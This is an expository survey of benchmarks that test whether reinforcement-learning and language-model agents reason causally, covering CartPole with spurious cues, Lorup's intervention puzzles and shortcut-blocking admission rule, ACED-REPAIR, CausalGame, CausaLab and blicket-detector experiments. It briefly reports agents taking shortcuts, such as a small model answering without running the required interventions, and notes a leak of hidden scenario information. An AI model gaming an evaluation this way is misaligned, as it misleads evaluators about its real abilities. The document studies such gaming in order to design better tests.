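A comparison between two agents doesn't show which is better at ignoring false cues if the builder has already removed the cues for one of them. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) used CartPole, a standard task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Four numbers describe the cart and the pole. The researchers added eight more that indicated the best action during training but became noise in the test. An ordinary agent, trained with the PPO algorithm, received all twelve numbers, while their "CausalPPO" agent received only the original four.

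| Version of CartPole | CausalPPO: training → test | Ordinary PPO: training → test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 → 500 | 416 → 15 |
| Longer pole | 487 → 487 | 460 → 23 |
| Heavier pole | 346 → 347 | 490 → 14 |

The paper reports that CausalPPO removes 99.8% to 100% of the drop in performance. This result was almost guaranteed, because CausalPPO never receives the eight extra numbers, so its training and test environments are the same. It is ordinary PPO playing ordinary CartPole, and the researchers removed the misleading inputs by hand. The other agent's collapse is useful evidence that PPO relies on such cues, but the experiment can't show whether any method can work out which of the twelve numbers to ignore. Testing that would require giving both agents all twelve, just as RSC-SAC and plain SAC received the same inputs in the driving tasks described earlier.

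In another of the paper's experiments, only the "causal" policy receives a noisy measurement of the hidden confounder, and it earns 65% more than the standard policy. Again, the difference in inputs could account for the whole result.

The builder must also give the agent an action that separates the cue from the cause. In the lamp room, this was using the switch. In Lorup's causal-intervention family, the agent may set one variable at a time to a value within a stated range, and each intervention returns the averages from 20 new samples.

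### Humidity, pressure and growth

One of Lorup's published episodes has four variables: growth, humidity, pressure and turbidity. The agent has to name the direct causes of growth using at most four interventions. It starts with the averages and covariances of 200 passive observations. It is also told that all effects are linear, that there may be a hidden common cause, and that every direct effect on growth has a magnitude of at least 0.6 per unit.

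The hidden truth is that humidity raises pressure, and pressure raises both growth and turbidity. A hidden cause also drives both humidity and growth.

A regression of growth on the other variables would wrongly suggest that humidity affects growth. Regression measures whether humidity still helps to predict growth among samples with the same pressure. Humidity does help, because it carries information about the hidden cause, which also affects growth.

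Lorup's scripted solver made three interventions:

| | Humidity | Pressure | Turbidity | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 8.38 | 12.39 | 21.94 | 21.88 |
| Humidity set to 13.3 | 13.3 | 17.90 | 26.89 | 28.57 |
| Pressure set to 18.2 | 8.61 | 18.2 | 27.01 | 29.41 |
| Turbidity set to 27.8 | 8.23 | 12.05 | 27.8 | 21.29 |

Setting humidity changes all the other variables, including growth, so humidity causes growth, either directly or through another variable. An agent that stopped here, or that listed every variable that changes growth when set, would give the same wrong answer as the regression.

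Setting pressure changes growth and turbidity but leaves humidity about the same. Setting turbidity changes little else. Growth drops slightly, from 21.88 to 21.29, which gives an idea of how much averages of 20 samples vary by chance. Pressure must therefore affect growth directly, since neither humidity nor turbidity could be passing the effect on.

Whether humidity also has a direct effect is a matter of arithmetic:

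1. Raising pressure by 5.81 raised growth by 7.53, or about 1.30 per unit.
2. Raising humidity by 4.92 raised pressure by 5.51. Through pressure alone, this should raise growth by 5.51 × 1.30 = 7.1.
3. Growth actually rose by 6.7, which is 0.4 less and within the range of chance.
4. A direct effect of at least 0.6 per unit would have shifted growth by a further 4.92 × 0.6 = 3.0 in one direction or the other.

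The solver answered "pressure", which was correct.

### Making sure the truth can be found

Step 4 relies on the guaranteed minimum direct effect of 0.6. If direct effects could be arbitrarily small, no batch of 20 samples could rule one out, and agents would lose marks for missing effects they couldn't detect. Lorup applies identifiability filters, which reject any instance where the allowed experiments can't make the distinction the answer requires.

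Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, found that DiscoverPhysics, a published benchmark where agents work out altered laws of motion, grades agents on a distinction that no experiment can make in two of its eleven public worlds. The grading guide gives more credit for identifying a "fractional operator" than for identifying an ordinary power law. But the fractional force with parameter α is exactly a power law in which force falls with distance r as 1/r^(3−2α). With α = 0.5, it is the inverse-square law. An agent could therefore predict every trajectory perfectly and still lose marks for calling the force a power law.

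Gogleva and colleagues ran such a check on their own organisms. Each has one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, that the agent must identify by experiment. Because the researchers know the full model, they could simulate every possible fault under every permitted intervention. In 14 of the 60 organisms, only the true fault fitted the initial symptoms. In 39, other faults also fitted, but permitted experiments could rule them out. In the remaining 7, at least one wrong fault would have produced the same results as the true one in every permitted experiment, so the agent could only guess between them.

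The number of experiments an agent is allowed also affects what the environment tests. Finding one contaminated sample among 32 takes five pooled tests if each test halves the candidates, and Lorup's easiest version of this puzzle allows exactly five. With four tests the puzzle would be impossible, and with 31 an agent could test the samples one by one without planning. To see which skills a budget requires, Lorup uses a program that runs every allowed experiment in a fixed order and then analyses the results as well as possible. In a family of puzzles about choosing between four candidate mechanisms, the program succeeds on 98% to 100% of instances, so the only difficulty is the analysis. In a family about guessing a hidden rule for triples of numbers, it succeeds on 2% to 28%, so an agent has to choose its experiments well.

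### An admission rule

Lorup accepts a difficulty level only after scripted programs have played 64 development instances of it. These programs receive exactly the same observations an agent would.

- An "oracle" tracks which hypotheses still fit the evidence, runs the experiment that best divides them, and answers when one is left. It must succeed on at least 0.75 of the instances, or 48 of 64.
- The strongest plausible policy that makes no deductions, such as a regression on passive observations, may succeed on at most 0.25, or 16 of 64.
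- Specific shortcuts, such as measuring only at the two safety limits or submitting the right answer to a different instance, may each succeed on at most 0.35, or 22 of 64.

Requiring a minimum success rate for the oracle rules out impossible levels, and capping the success rates of the non-deductive policy and the best shortcut rules out levels that an agent could pass without reasoning. At the three main levels of the causal-intervention family, the oracle succeeded on 94% to 100% of instances, the non-deductive policy on none, and the best shortcut on at most 5%.

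Lorup acknowledges that the gate can catch only shortcuts that somebody has thought of and written down. The gate also doesn't apply to every known shortcut. In a family about controlling a machine, one rule of thumb solves 44% to 72% of instances at the levels with several stages, and Lorup reports this without excluding those levels. Sampling error can also let a policy through when its success rate is near the limit. A policy with a true success rate of 30% would pass the 25% limit about one time in four. In a later check on fresh instances, one level's non-deductive policy solved 17 of 64, one more than the rule allows.

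Anyone who has the generator can produce unlimited practice instances, so a secret key, which Lorup never distributes, determines the instances used for final scores. Outsiders can test a model on the main levels through a hosted service, which shows only the observations, the reward, and whether the episode has ended or succeeded.

Keeping instances secret doesn't help if the builder tunes the test on them. Lorup discloses doing this to some extent with the harder levels. Lorup wanted one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to solve 10% to 40% of the hardest instances in each family, and checked progress towards that target on the withheld set. This tuning makes that model look worse compared with others.

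### Breaking one correlation in a trained policy

A tester may also want to know what an existing agent relies on. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, start from situations the agent handles well and break one correlation at a time:

1. They pick critical states, where the agent expects more future reward than in any state it could reach with one action. In a taxi game, these are the moments just before picking up or dropping off a passenger.
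2. In each critical state they force one feature to a new value and leave the others alone. They keep the result only if the agent met that combination at most once in its recorded play.
3. They let the agent continue for a few steps and record its reward.
4. From the same starting point, they run other policies that learned the task without access to certain features.

The last step guards against blaming the agent for failing a test that no policy could pass. Moving the taxi's destination to the far side of the map would lower any policy's reward. If the agent fails but a policy that never saw some feature does well, the situation was solvable and that feature probably misled the agent. If every policy fails, the results provide little evidence about the agent.

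In the taxi game, the researchers added a description of the passenger that normally matched the destination, and trained a policy to rely on it. The method flagged four of the 16 critical states it examined, all of them drop-offs, one for each possible destination. It flagged none of the pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter yet.

In a traffic game, another policy had learned to copy the car in front instead of responding to the traffic light. The method flagged the state where the light was red and the car in front drove on. A policy that couldn't see what the other car was doing stopped correctly in that state, but it would be unsafe elsewhere, because avoiding a collision requires tracking the other car. De Haan et al.'s search looks for one set of inputs to use in every state, so it can't exclude the other car's behavior in one state and include it in others.

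The evidence is preliminary. Gajcin and Dusparic created the faulty policies themselves by scrambling the true feature during training. In the taxi game, they compared only four of the 32 possible sets of features and used knowledge of the task to choose them. Parts of the procedure are also manual. Altering one feature at a time could miss a policy that relies on two false cues that can substitute for each other.

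As a control, this method uses agents that can't see certain features, to show whether the altered task is solvable. The CartPole experiment used such an agent as its proposed solution.

### Removing the cue or reversing it

A shifted environment can make the cue uninformative, as in CartPole, or make it point the wrong way, as in the coloured-digits test. The lamp room shows what each choice can detect. The table gives the average gain per round for four policies, the last of which has a clear window available.

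| Policy | Original wiring | Lamp random | Lamp reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door when the lamp is lit | 0.07 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Open the door when the lamp is dark | −0.17 | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Never open the door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Look through the window | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Reversing the lamp is a more sensitive test than randomizing it. An agent that follows the lamp loses twice as much when it is reversed, so a tester needs roughly a quarter as many rounds to detect the loss. But a test with only reversed worlds rewards an agent for doing the opposite of whatever the cue suggests. In Rovai's set with strong confounding, PolicyGate made the right decision in 24% of cases, so a rule that always did the opposite would have been right in 76%, and almost every time at the highest strengths. Mixing reversed worlds with ordinary ones, without telling the agent which is which, prevents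 an agent from succeeding this way.

Removing a cue can make the input unfamiliar, as the red paddle and ball did in Breakout, and the agent may fail for that reason alone. This could explain part of the ordinary agent's collapse in CartPole. Shuffling the cue's recorded values avoids the problem because each value stays familiar and only its pairing with the outcome changes.

An agent can rely partly on a cue and still pass both tests. Suppose a model's output is 0.4 × lamp + 0.6 × window, where each signal is +1 or −1 and a positive output means "reward". When the lamp is reversed, the output in a round with a reward is still +0.2, so the decision is right. The lamp's influence would matter only if the window became less reliable. A tester must change the cue alone and measure how far the output moves to detect that influence, much as Yang and colleagues did when they compared identical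 questions with and without a tag.

It is best to run all three conditions. An agent that does well under the original wiring and no worse in the other two is relying on something better than the lamp. The original condition is needed to rule out an agent that never opens the door, since its performance wouldn't drop in the other two either.

### Scoring the result and the explanation separately

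In Gogleva and colleagues' experiments, the agent first names the fault and then proposes a treatment. A treatment succeeds if it brings the organism's three measured traits back to their healthy range. A diagnosis is correct only if it names both the faulty component and how it has failed. Claude Opus 4.6 successfully treated all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated all 20 and diagnosed 35%. Random guessing among the 43 possible faults would be right about 2% of the time, so the models had learned something about the causes, but far less than their treatment results suggest.

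The two scores can differ because a gene further down the chain can compensate for the fault. If a stuck gene keeps a second gene too active, suppressing the second one restores the traits but leaves the fault in place. That is good enough for some purposes, but the treatment depends on the rest of the network staying as it is, so it may stop working when another part changes. A score based only on the treatment doesn't measure this risk. The agent also has to submit its diagnosis before the treatment, so it can't revise the diagnosis after seeing the outcome.

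A correct answer may also come from the wrong method. Some of Lorup's causal-intervention tasks ask for the size of a joint effect, within a published tolerance. Estimates from passive observations alone fall within that tolerance in 7% to 16% of development instances. This is well below the limits of the admission rule, but it matters for a weak model with a similar success rate. After training on the suite, one small model answered most of these questions without running any interventions. Lorup therefore recommends checking the recorded experiments as well as the answer when a model's success rate is low, and accepting an episode for training only if the agent ran the intervention the question called for.

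## How language-model agents fare in worlds built to mislead

In 2026, three groups of researchers placed language-model agents in systems with hidden causal structure and scored their explanations as well as their answers. In ACED-REPAIR the agent repairs a failing production system, in CausalGame it designs drones, and in CausaLab it predicts a property of a crystal. The agents' answers were correct more often than their explanations. The size of that gap depends heavily on how each benchmark scores an explanation.

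### Repairing a system with misleading records

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) simulates production systems in ten domains, including greenhouses, data centres and clinical wards. In each world, a hidden cause has lowered a true objective. The agent never sees this objective, but it does see a reported outcome that usually tracks it. The agent can also measure 26 signals and adjust about 25 controls. Some controls, called levers, act on the hidden cause, while others relieve only the symptoms, do harm or do nothing. The names and units are realistic, but a program assigns the causal roles at random, so knowing about real greenhouses helps little.

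In one greenhouse, the irrigation runs about 12 times a day when it should run about 26. Through several hidden steps, this damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing the cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with the yield, but only through a hidden factor, the plants' planting group. Correcting the irrigation raises a typical unit's yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

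The agent has 15 experiments. It can measure 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400. It can also analyse the data in Python. The score for its recommended fix is the share of the possible improvement that the fix achieves:

B = (U(fix) − U(no change)) / (U(best fix) − U(no change))

U is the average true objective, and the best fix comes from a search over combinations of up to three controls. A harmful fix scores 0, and a fix passes if B is at least 0.9. If correct irrigation is the best fix in the greenhouse, a fix must bring the yield to about 1,005 to pass.

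The agent must also name a signal that marks the hidden cause, the decoys that merely correlate with the outcome, and the direction each lever works. Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if the fix passes and this explanation scores at least 0.8.

Each world has one of nine causal structures. The table gives the share of worlds that each of three leading models fixed, regardless of its explanation. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cover all 540 test worlds. Those for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol are averages of three runs on a set of 54.

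| Structure | What misleads | What works | Astra | Sol | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A correlate of the outcome looks like its cause | Act on an upstream setting | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Selection | The records leave out some units | Compare interventions | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| Confounded reversal | A helpful change looks harmful | Go against the recorded trend | 56% | 39% | 38% |
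| Instrument only | Only one control reaches the hidden cause | Find that control and its dose | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| Surrogate trap | A control improves only the reported outcome | Ignore that control | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Dose window | The effect reverses beyond a certain dose | Test doses on both sides | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Competing causes | Two causes each explain part of the loss | Fix both | 6% | 0% | 2% |
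| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly together | Combine them | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one group and harms another | Treat the groups differently and fix a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

In a made-up example of a confounded reversal, growers give two units of feed to healthy beds and three to beds with a hidden disease. Each unit of feed adds 5 to a basic yield of 90, and the disease subtracts 20. Healthy beds therefore yield 100 and diseased beds 85, so in the records, more feed appears to lower the yield. If half the beds are diseased, the average yield is 92.5. Giving every bed four units raises the average to 100, and giving every bed one unit lowers it to 85. An agent that tries both will learn that more feed raises the yield, but one that only tries cutting the feed may conclude that changing the feed doesn't help.

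In the surrogate trap, the misleading control raises the reported outcome, so testing alone doesn't expose it. Suppose one control adds 30 to the reported outcome and nothing to the true objective, while another adds 20 to both. The first looks better on the reported outcome, so the agent has to notice from the other signals that only the second affects the underlying problem. The surrogate trap was still one of the easier structures. One possible reason is that the useless control does no harm, so an agent can pass by recommending both.

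Successful fixes are rare in the table's two hardest rows. GPT-6 Astra's 6% is one success in 18 attempts. Both structures require two separate repairs, and an agent that fixes one real cause sees the outcome improve and may stop looking for the other. In three hidden-subtype worlds, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the correct rule for treating the two groups but did not fix the second cause.

### Where the investigations stop

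Chen and colleagues tested 12 models. On the set of 54 worlds, they accepted 43% of GPT-6 Astra's answers, 32% of GPT-6.1 Sol's and 17% of Claude Opus 5.5's. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights scored below 4%. If explanations are ignored, the top three models fixed 53%, 44% and 38% of these worlds, respectively.

The simulator can grade every experiment as if it were the final answer, so the researchers could trace how far each investigation got. The table shows the first run for each of six of the models.

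| Step reached | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a true lever by itself | 94% | 91% | 59% | 67% | 57% | 15% |
| Tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 59% | 54% | 13% |
| Ran a working fix | 50% | 44% | 39% | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| Recommended a working fix | 50% | 50% | 39% | 15% | 2% | 0% |
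| Also explained it | 41% | 43% | 17% | 4% | 2% | 0% |

The two GPT-6 models almost always found a true lever and the right direction. Their failed answers most often lacked a second control or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 usually failed at an earlier step, and in about a quarter of the worlds where it tested a true lever, it never tried the helpful direction. Agents that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time.

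Memory also limited some of the models. On each turn, the agent sees only the latest result and its own notes from the turn before. When the agents saw the full history, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 4% to 19%. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 52% of worlds, up from 39%, though its acceptance rate barely moved. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no clear change. These figures are rough because there were only 54 worlds. GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance rate was 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs under identical conditions.

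### A script that nearly matches the best agent

The most informative comparison is with a short script that had the same 15 experiments:

1. It takes one batch of measurements and ranks the controls by how their settings correlate with the outcome.
2. It tests the top three in both directions.
3. It searches for the best dose of the best one or two.

The correlation script fixed 51% of the 54 worlds, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra and 13% for a script that chose controls and doses at random. On all 540 worlds, the correlation script fixed 52.8%. It fixed none of the worlds with competing causes or hidden subtypes, and 68% of the worlds with the other seven structures. GPT-6 Astra fixed 67% of the worlds with those seven structures in its smaller set.

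Ranking by correlation works even in worlds designed to defeat correlational fixes because the script uses correlations only to choose what to test, and then goes by the results. In the plant-feed example, feed correlates strongly with yield, so the script would probably test it, and trying both more and less would reveal the right direction. If a false cue is on the list, the script wastes only a few experiments on it.

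The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the script keeps all its data while they had to rely on notes. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra fixed 65% of worlds, clearly more than the script's 51%. The script also can't explain the mechanism well. Still, its result means that fixing half of these worlds is not evidence of causal understanding, since a disciplined routine for testing the obvious candidate causes can do the same. Lorup's admission rule, which caps the strongest policy without deduction at 25%, is meant to prevent this problem, though it is debatable whether a script that runs experiments counts as such a policy.

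The paper's second suite, ACED-QUERY, tests agents on questions that already specify the causal effect or decision at issue. With the best of three agent designs, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94% on the main tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90%. GPT-6 Astra, the best model at repairs, scored between 41% and 77% depending on the design. Gemini 3.1 Pro could evidently answer a causal question it was given, but it almost never found a repair when it had to decide what to ask.

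### Drones that survive by losing an antenna

*CausalGame*, by a different group (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested 30 somewhat older models on 14 drone-design scenarios. The agent divides armour between components such as the engine, the cockpit and the antenna. It can fly 200 test drones in up to ten batches, then submits one design for a fleet of 1,000 drones. In most scenarios, the agent wins if at least 75% of the fleet survives.

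In the antenna trap, most flights meet a storm that can wreck the antenna. The flight records cover only surviving drones, which often come back with a damaged antenna, so strengthening it looks sensible. But a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone:

antenna health = max(0, 50 − damage + min(3.5 × armour, 0.8 × damage))

chance of detection = P + 0.75 × health / 50 if the antenna works, or 0.3 × P if it doesn't

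P is the basic chance of detection. If P is 0.2 and the storm does 60 points of damage, the results are:

| Antenna armour | Antenna health after the storm | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% |
| 10 (the default) | 25 | 58% |
| 20 | 38 | 77% |

The best design therefore leaves the antenna without any armour, and about 82% of drones survive.

The deployment-zone trap imitates an old puzzle about cholera, in which living at a higher altitude seemed to protect people but the real cause was contaminated water lower down. A hidden zone determines both a drone's altitude and the level of electromagnetic interference, which cuts off communications. Low-flying drones are lost more often, so a stronger engine looks like the solution. But the chance of failure is

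max(0, 1.5 × (remaining interference − 0.1))

With interference at 0.6, an unprotected drone fails 75% of the time. A shield at strength 25 blocks 37.5% of the original interference, and one of five optional modules blocks another 55%. The remaining 7.5%, or 0.045, is too low to make the drone fail. The other four modules don't protect against interference.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival, 68.0%, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. In two of the scenarios, no model got above 35%, and in both, conditions change between the test flights and the final evaluation. One has storms on 70% of test flights but only 30% of final flights, which reverses the best choice of antenna armour. An agent that doesn't know about the change can't discover it by experimenting beforehand, so low scores there are poor evidence about causal reasoning.

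Without those two scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, averages 74.4%. It averages 79.0% in the six antenna scenarios, close to the optimum, and 69.9% in the remaining six deployment-zone scenarios. So it mostly handled the antenna trap but had more difficulty with hidden interference.

A policy that uses no data does surprisingly well against the interference. Setting every component's armour to the maximum wins four of the six ordinary deployment-zone scenarios, with about 78% survival. The 30 models averaged between 60% and 71% in those six. This is a fault in the benchmark, because an agent can score well there without knowing about interference. It also reflects badly on the agents, since most of them would have done better by setting all armour to the maximum.

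Average survival across the models rose from 63.8% to 72.5% when Chen and colleagues replaced the selective flight records with balanced ones. When agents received all the data together and submitted a design in a single turn, balanced records raised survival almost as much, from 65.4% to 72.6%. The researchers suggest that biased records do more harm over many turns because they lead agents to make biased test flights, but a difference of 1.5 points between the two gains is weak support for that.

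Giving a model more computation for reasoning did not consistently raise its score. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% at its standard setting, 67.8% at a high setting and 65.4% at the highest. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 58.7% without extended reasoning and 59.1% with it.

Some early scores were too high because information about the hidden scenarios had leaked to the agents. The researchers fixed the leak before collecting the published results.

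### Reports with almost no causal reasoning

Each drone designer also had to write a short report, which three language models graded. To earn credit for causal reasoning, the designer had to identify the true mechanism, point out the false cue and explain the chain of cause and effect. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned it. In the deployment-zone family, two sessions reached near-optimal survival, and both scored zero for causal reasoning.

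The rate of 5% to 7% probably understates what the agents understood. The graders saw only a final reflection and a summary of actions, so an agent that understood the antenna but wrote mainly about its survival rate would get no credit. Agreement between the graders was moderate on causal reasoning and good on the other criteria. In one of the three graded sessions printed in the paper, the grader gave zero for identifying the mechanism on the grounds that it had not received a description of the true one. If that happened often, the rate is too low.

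The designs provide evidence that doesn't depend on graders. Chen and colleagues examined 504 sessions with the antenna trap. In 74.4% of them, the agent tried at most two values for at least one component. In 9.7%, it tried a nearly unprotected antenna and then submitted a design with the default armour or more. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 did this after 70% of its lightly armoured drones had survived.

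Two sessions show the difference between a lucky guess and an explanation that guides the next test. GPT-OSS-120B doubled the antenna armour from 10 to 20, and only 6 of 10 drones survived. It raised the possibility that the antenna was attracting the enemy and removed the armour, after which 17 of 20 survived. Its final design achieved 82.5%. MiMo-V2-Flash increased the armour from 5 to 15, and only 9 of 20 drones survived. It then added armour to the camera and gun as well, which is close to confirmation bias. It never tried an unprotected antenna, and its final design achieved 53.2%.

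Understanding the mechanism also seems to help a design's test results carry over to the final evaluation. In sessions where 75% to 85% of test drones survived, designs by agents that earned full credit for causal reasoning did 3.0 points better in the final evaluation than in testing. The other designs did 4.5 points worse, as expected if agents had picked ones that did well by chance in small batches. Few sessions earned full credit, so this evidence is tentative.

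### Correct predictions from an incomplete graph

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can work out a whole causal graph. The agent works in a simulated laboratory with crystals that have properties such as temperature and conductivity. A hidden structural causal model with three to seven variables determines how these properties affect one another and the crystal's resonance frequency. In most worlds, each variable is a fixed base value plus a weighted sum of its causes. The agent receives a few records, can adjust the properties of one crystal, and must predict the frequency of another. At every step, it also writes down its current estimate of the graph and its equation for the frequency.

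An adjustment here is weaker than do(X = x) because it changes a property's base value, but the property's other causes still affect it. If temperature is its base value plus twice the pressure, setting the base to 50 when the pressure is 10 gives a temperature of 70. The agent's instructions explain this.

The edge score is an F1 score for the arrows in the graph. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the agent's arrows that are correct, and recall, the share of the true arrows that it found. On graphs with six variables, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting gave these results:

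| Evidence | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | Edge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 records | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 5 records | 90% | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 5 records and up to 20 interventions | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Up to 20 interventions only | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Yang and colleagues present the first row as evidence that an agent can predict correctly without recovering the mechanism. That is true, but the detailed scores suggest that the agent's mechanism was incomplete rather than wrong. Every arrow it drew was correct, and it found every arrow into the frequency, along with its weight. It had found the part of the mechanism that the prediction required, but left out how the other properties affect one another.

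That omission would matter if somebody changed a property that affects the frequency through another one. Suppose pressure raises temperature, and only temperature affects the frequency directly. The agent can predict the frequency of any crystal whose temperature it can read. But if asked what raising the pressure would do, it would wrongly predict no change in the frequency.

Leaving out those arrows may also have been right when only records were available. Pressure and temperature vary together whichever one affects the other, and often only an intervention can show the direction. Adding interventions to the same five records raised recall from 0.32 to 0.78. It also lowered the share of correct predictions from 90% to 80%, but that is a difference of five crystals out of 50 and could be chance. Interventions without any records produced poor graphs, so the combination clearly produced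 the best graphs overall.

Choosing the interventions well is part of the difficulty. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, the results of a well-chosen series of interventions, its share of correct predictions on four-variable graphs rose from 48% to 90%, but its edge score fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.73. The results seem to have helped it work out the frequency equation, much as extra records would, but not the rest of the graph.

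### Stopping too early

GPT-5-mini used only about half of its allowed interventions, whether it succeeded or failed. In successful runs, its final hypothesis mostly matched the data it already had, but in failed runs it often contradicted them.

Suppose an agent has two records, one with a frequency of 100 at temperature 50 and the other with a frequency of 130 at temperature 80. The equation "frequency = 50 + temperature" fits both. A third record shows a frequency of 150 at temperature 60, where the equation predicts 110. Something else must affect the frequency, but an agent that has stopped checking will still submit the equation.

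Yang and colleagues added a step in which the agent checks its final hypothesis against all the data it has collected. The share of correct predictions rose from 48% to 60%. The check needs no new experiments and no knowledge of the true answer, so it would be easy to use elsewhere. But the rise amounts to only six more successes in 50 runs of one small model, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

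Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate in ACED-REPAIR rose from 17% to 30% when it had 30 experiments instead of 15, so unused experiments were not the problem for every agent. Claude was working with about 25 controls, whereas GPT-5-mini's crystal had only three properties besides the frequency, so stopping early would harm the two agents' results to different degrees.

### Three measures of a right explanation

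| | ACED-REPAIR | CausalGame | CausaLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fix a failing system | Choose a drone design | Predict a frequency |
| Best result for the answer | 53% of worlds fixed | 68.0% of drones survive | 92% correct with six variables |
| What counts as an explanation | A marker, the decoys and the direction of each lever | A written report, graded by language models | The full causal graph |
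| Result for the explanation | 43% pass on both fix and explanation | 5–7% of sessions earn credit | Edge score of 0.47 |

The last row mixes different quantities, so it can't be used to rank the models' understanding across benchmarks. It is fairer to compare how often successful answers came with correct explanations. In the first run of ACED-REPAIR, the two GPT-6 models correctly explained more than four in five of their working fixes, and Claude Opus 5.5 fewer than half. CausalGame found almost no correct explanations, even among successful designs. ACED-REPAIR tested newer models and required specific items, whereas CausalGame required a report. Nobody has run the same models on both benchmarks, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes to the gap.

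The effect of extra reasoning also varies between benchmarks. It made little difference in CausalGame, but in CausaLab, Qwen3.5 drew better graphs at every size when it reasoned at length. The effect was largest in Lorup's suite, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 32 of 84 hard instances at its default effort and 57 at its maximum effort with a much larger allowance of text. Extra reasoning probably helps most when the difficulty lies in analysing evidence the agent already has, because it can't make up for tests the agent never ran.

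Another benchmark supports the comparison with simple scripts. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) asked agents to recover a graph from observations and a limited number of interventions. A classical method, which uses statistical tests to find the links and interventions to orient them, scored 42.7% on a measure like CausaLab's edge score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, slightly below the 23.6% for random graphs. The language models drew too many arrows, whereas GPT-5.2 drew too few in CausaLab when it had only records. The high score for random graphs suggests that the test needs improvement, and Deb and colleagues describe their results as an audit of the benchmark.

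### What synthetic worlds leave untested

Researchers can score agents exactly in synthetic worlds because they know every equation, but these worlds remove much of what an investigator would normally rely on. Knowing that irrigation affects yield doesn't help an agent in ACED-REPAIR, because irrigation may do nothing in the next greenhouse. This prevents agents from succeeding by reciting facts, but it also penalises them for using prior knowledge, which is usually sensible. A model that does badly there might do better in a real greenhouse, where most of what it has read about plants is true. Chen and colleagues propose adding worlds in which such knowledge narrows the search without giving away the answer.

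The worlds are also simpler than real systems. CausaLab has at most seven variables. ACED-REPAIR has many more, but no delayed effects or measurement errors. In all three benchmarks, the agent chooses from a list of possible changes, and each experiment uses only one unit of its budget. In a real hospital ward or factory, somebody would have to think of the experiment, get permission for it and accept the consequences if it went badly.

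The agents also had reason to be suspicious from the start. ACED-REPAIR asks them to name the decoys, CausalGame's instructions ask whether more armour always improves survival, and CausaLab's instructions tell them not to fit curves to the data. An agent doing ordinary work gets no such warning. The model that learned to search the web whenever it saw a tag had no reason to suspect that anybody had planted it. None of these three benchmarks measures whether an agent would become suspicious without a warning.

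## How agents choose experiments, and training them to choose better

In ACED-REPAIR, agents that had tested a working fix nearly always recommended it, so most failures came from never testing one. Psychologists use a much smaller puzzle, the blicket detector, to study how people choose experiments. The detector is a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Depending on the rule, it needs either a single blicket ("any one") or every blicket at once ("all together"). The learner has to work out which objects are blickets and which rule applies.

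### Four tests on a blicket detector

Suppose there are three objects, A, B and C, and exactly two of them are blickets. That leaves six possibilities, three for each rule.

| Objects on the machine | Any one: A, B | Any one: A, C | Any one: B, C | Together: A, B | Together: A, C | Together: B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | on | on | on | on | on | on |
| A and B | on | on | on | on | off | off |
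| A | on | on | off | off | off | off |
| B | on | off | on | off | off | off |

In this episode, A and B are the blickets and the machine needs both:

1. The learner puts all three objects on the machine, and it lights up. It would have done so in all six cases, so the learner has found out nothing.
2. A and B light it too. This rules out the last two columns and leaves four possibilities.
3. A alone leaves it dark, which rules out the first two columns.
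4. B alone leaves it dark as well, so only "A and B together" remains.

After step 2, three of the four remaining possibilities are "any one" rules. A learner who stopped there would probably choose one of them and be wrong.

Expected information gain measures how much a test should reduce the learner's uncertainty on average. With N equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty is log₂ N bits, so here it starts at 2.58. Placing A and B leaves four possibilities if the machine lights up, which happens in four cases out of six, and two possibilities otherwise. The expected gain is

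2.58 − (4/6 × 2 + 2/6 × 1) = 0.92 bits

An agent learns nothing by placing all three objects on the machine. But Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* that an agent rewarded whenever the machine lights up should place all three every time.

### Children, adults and language models

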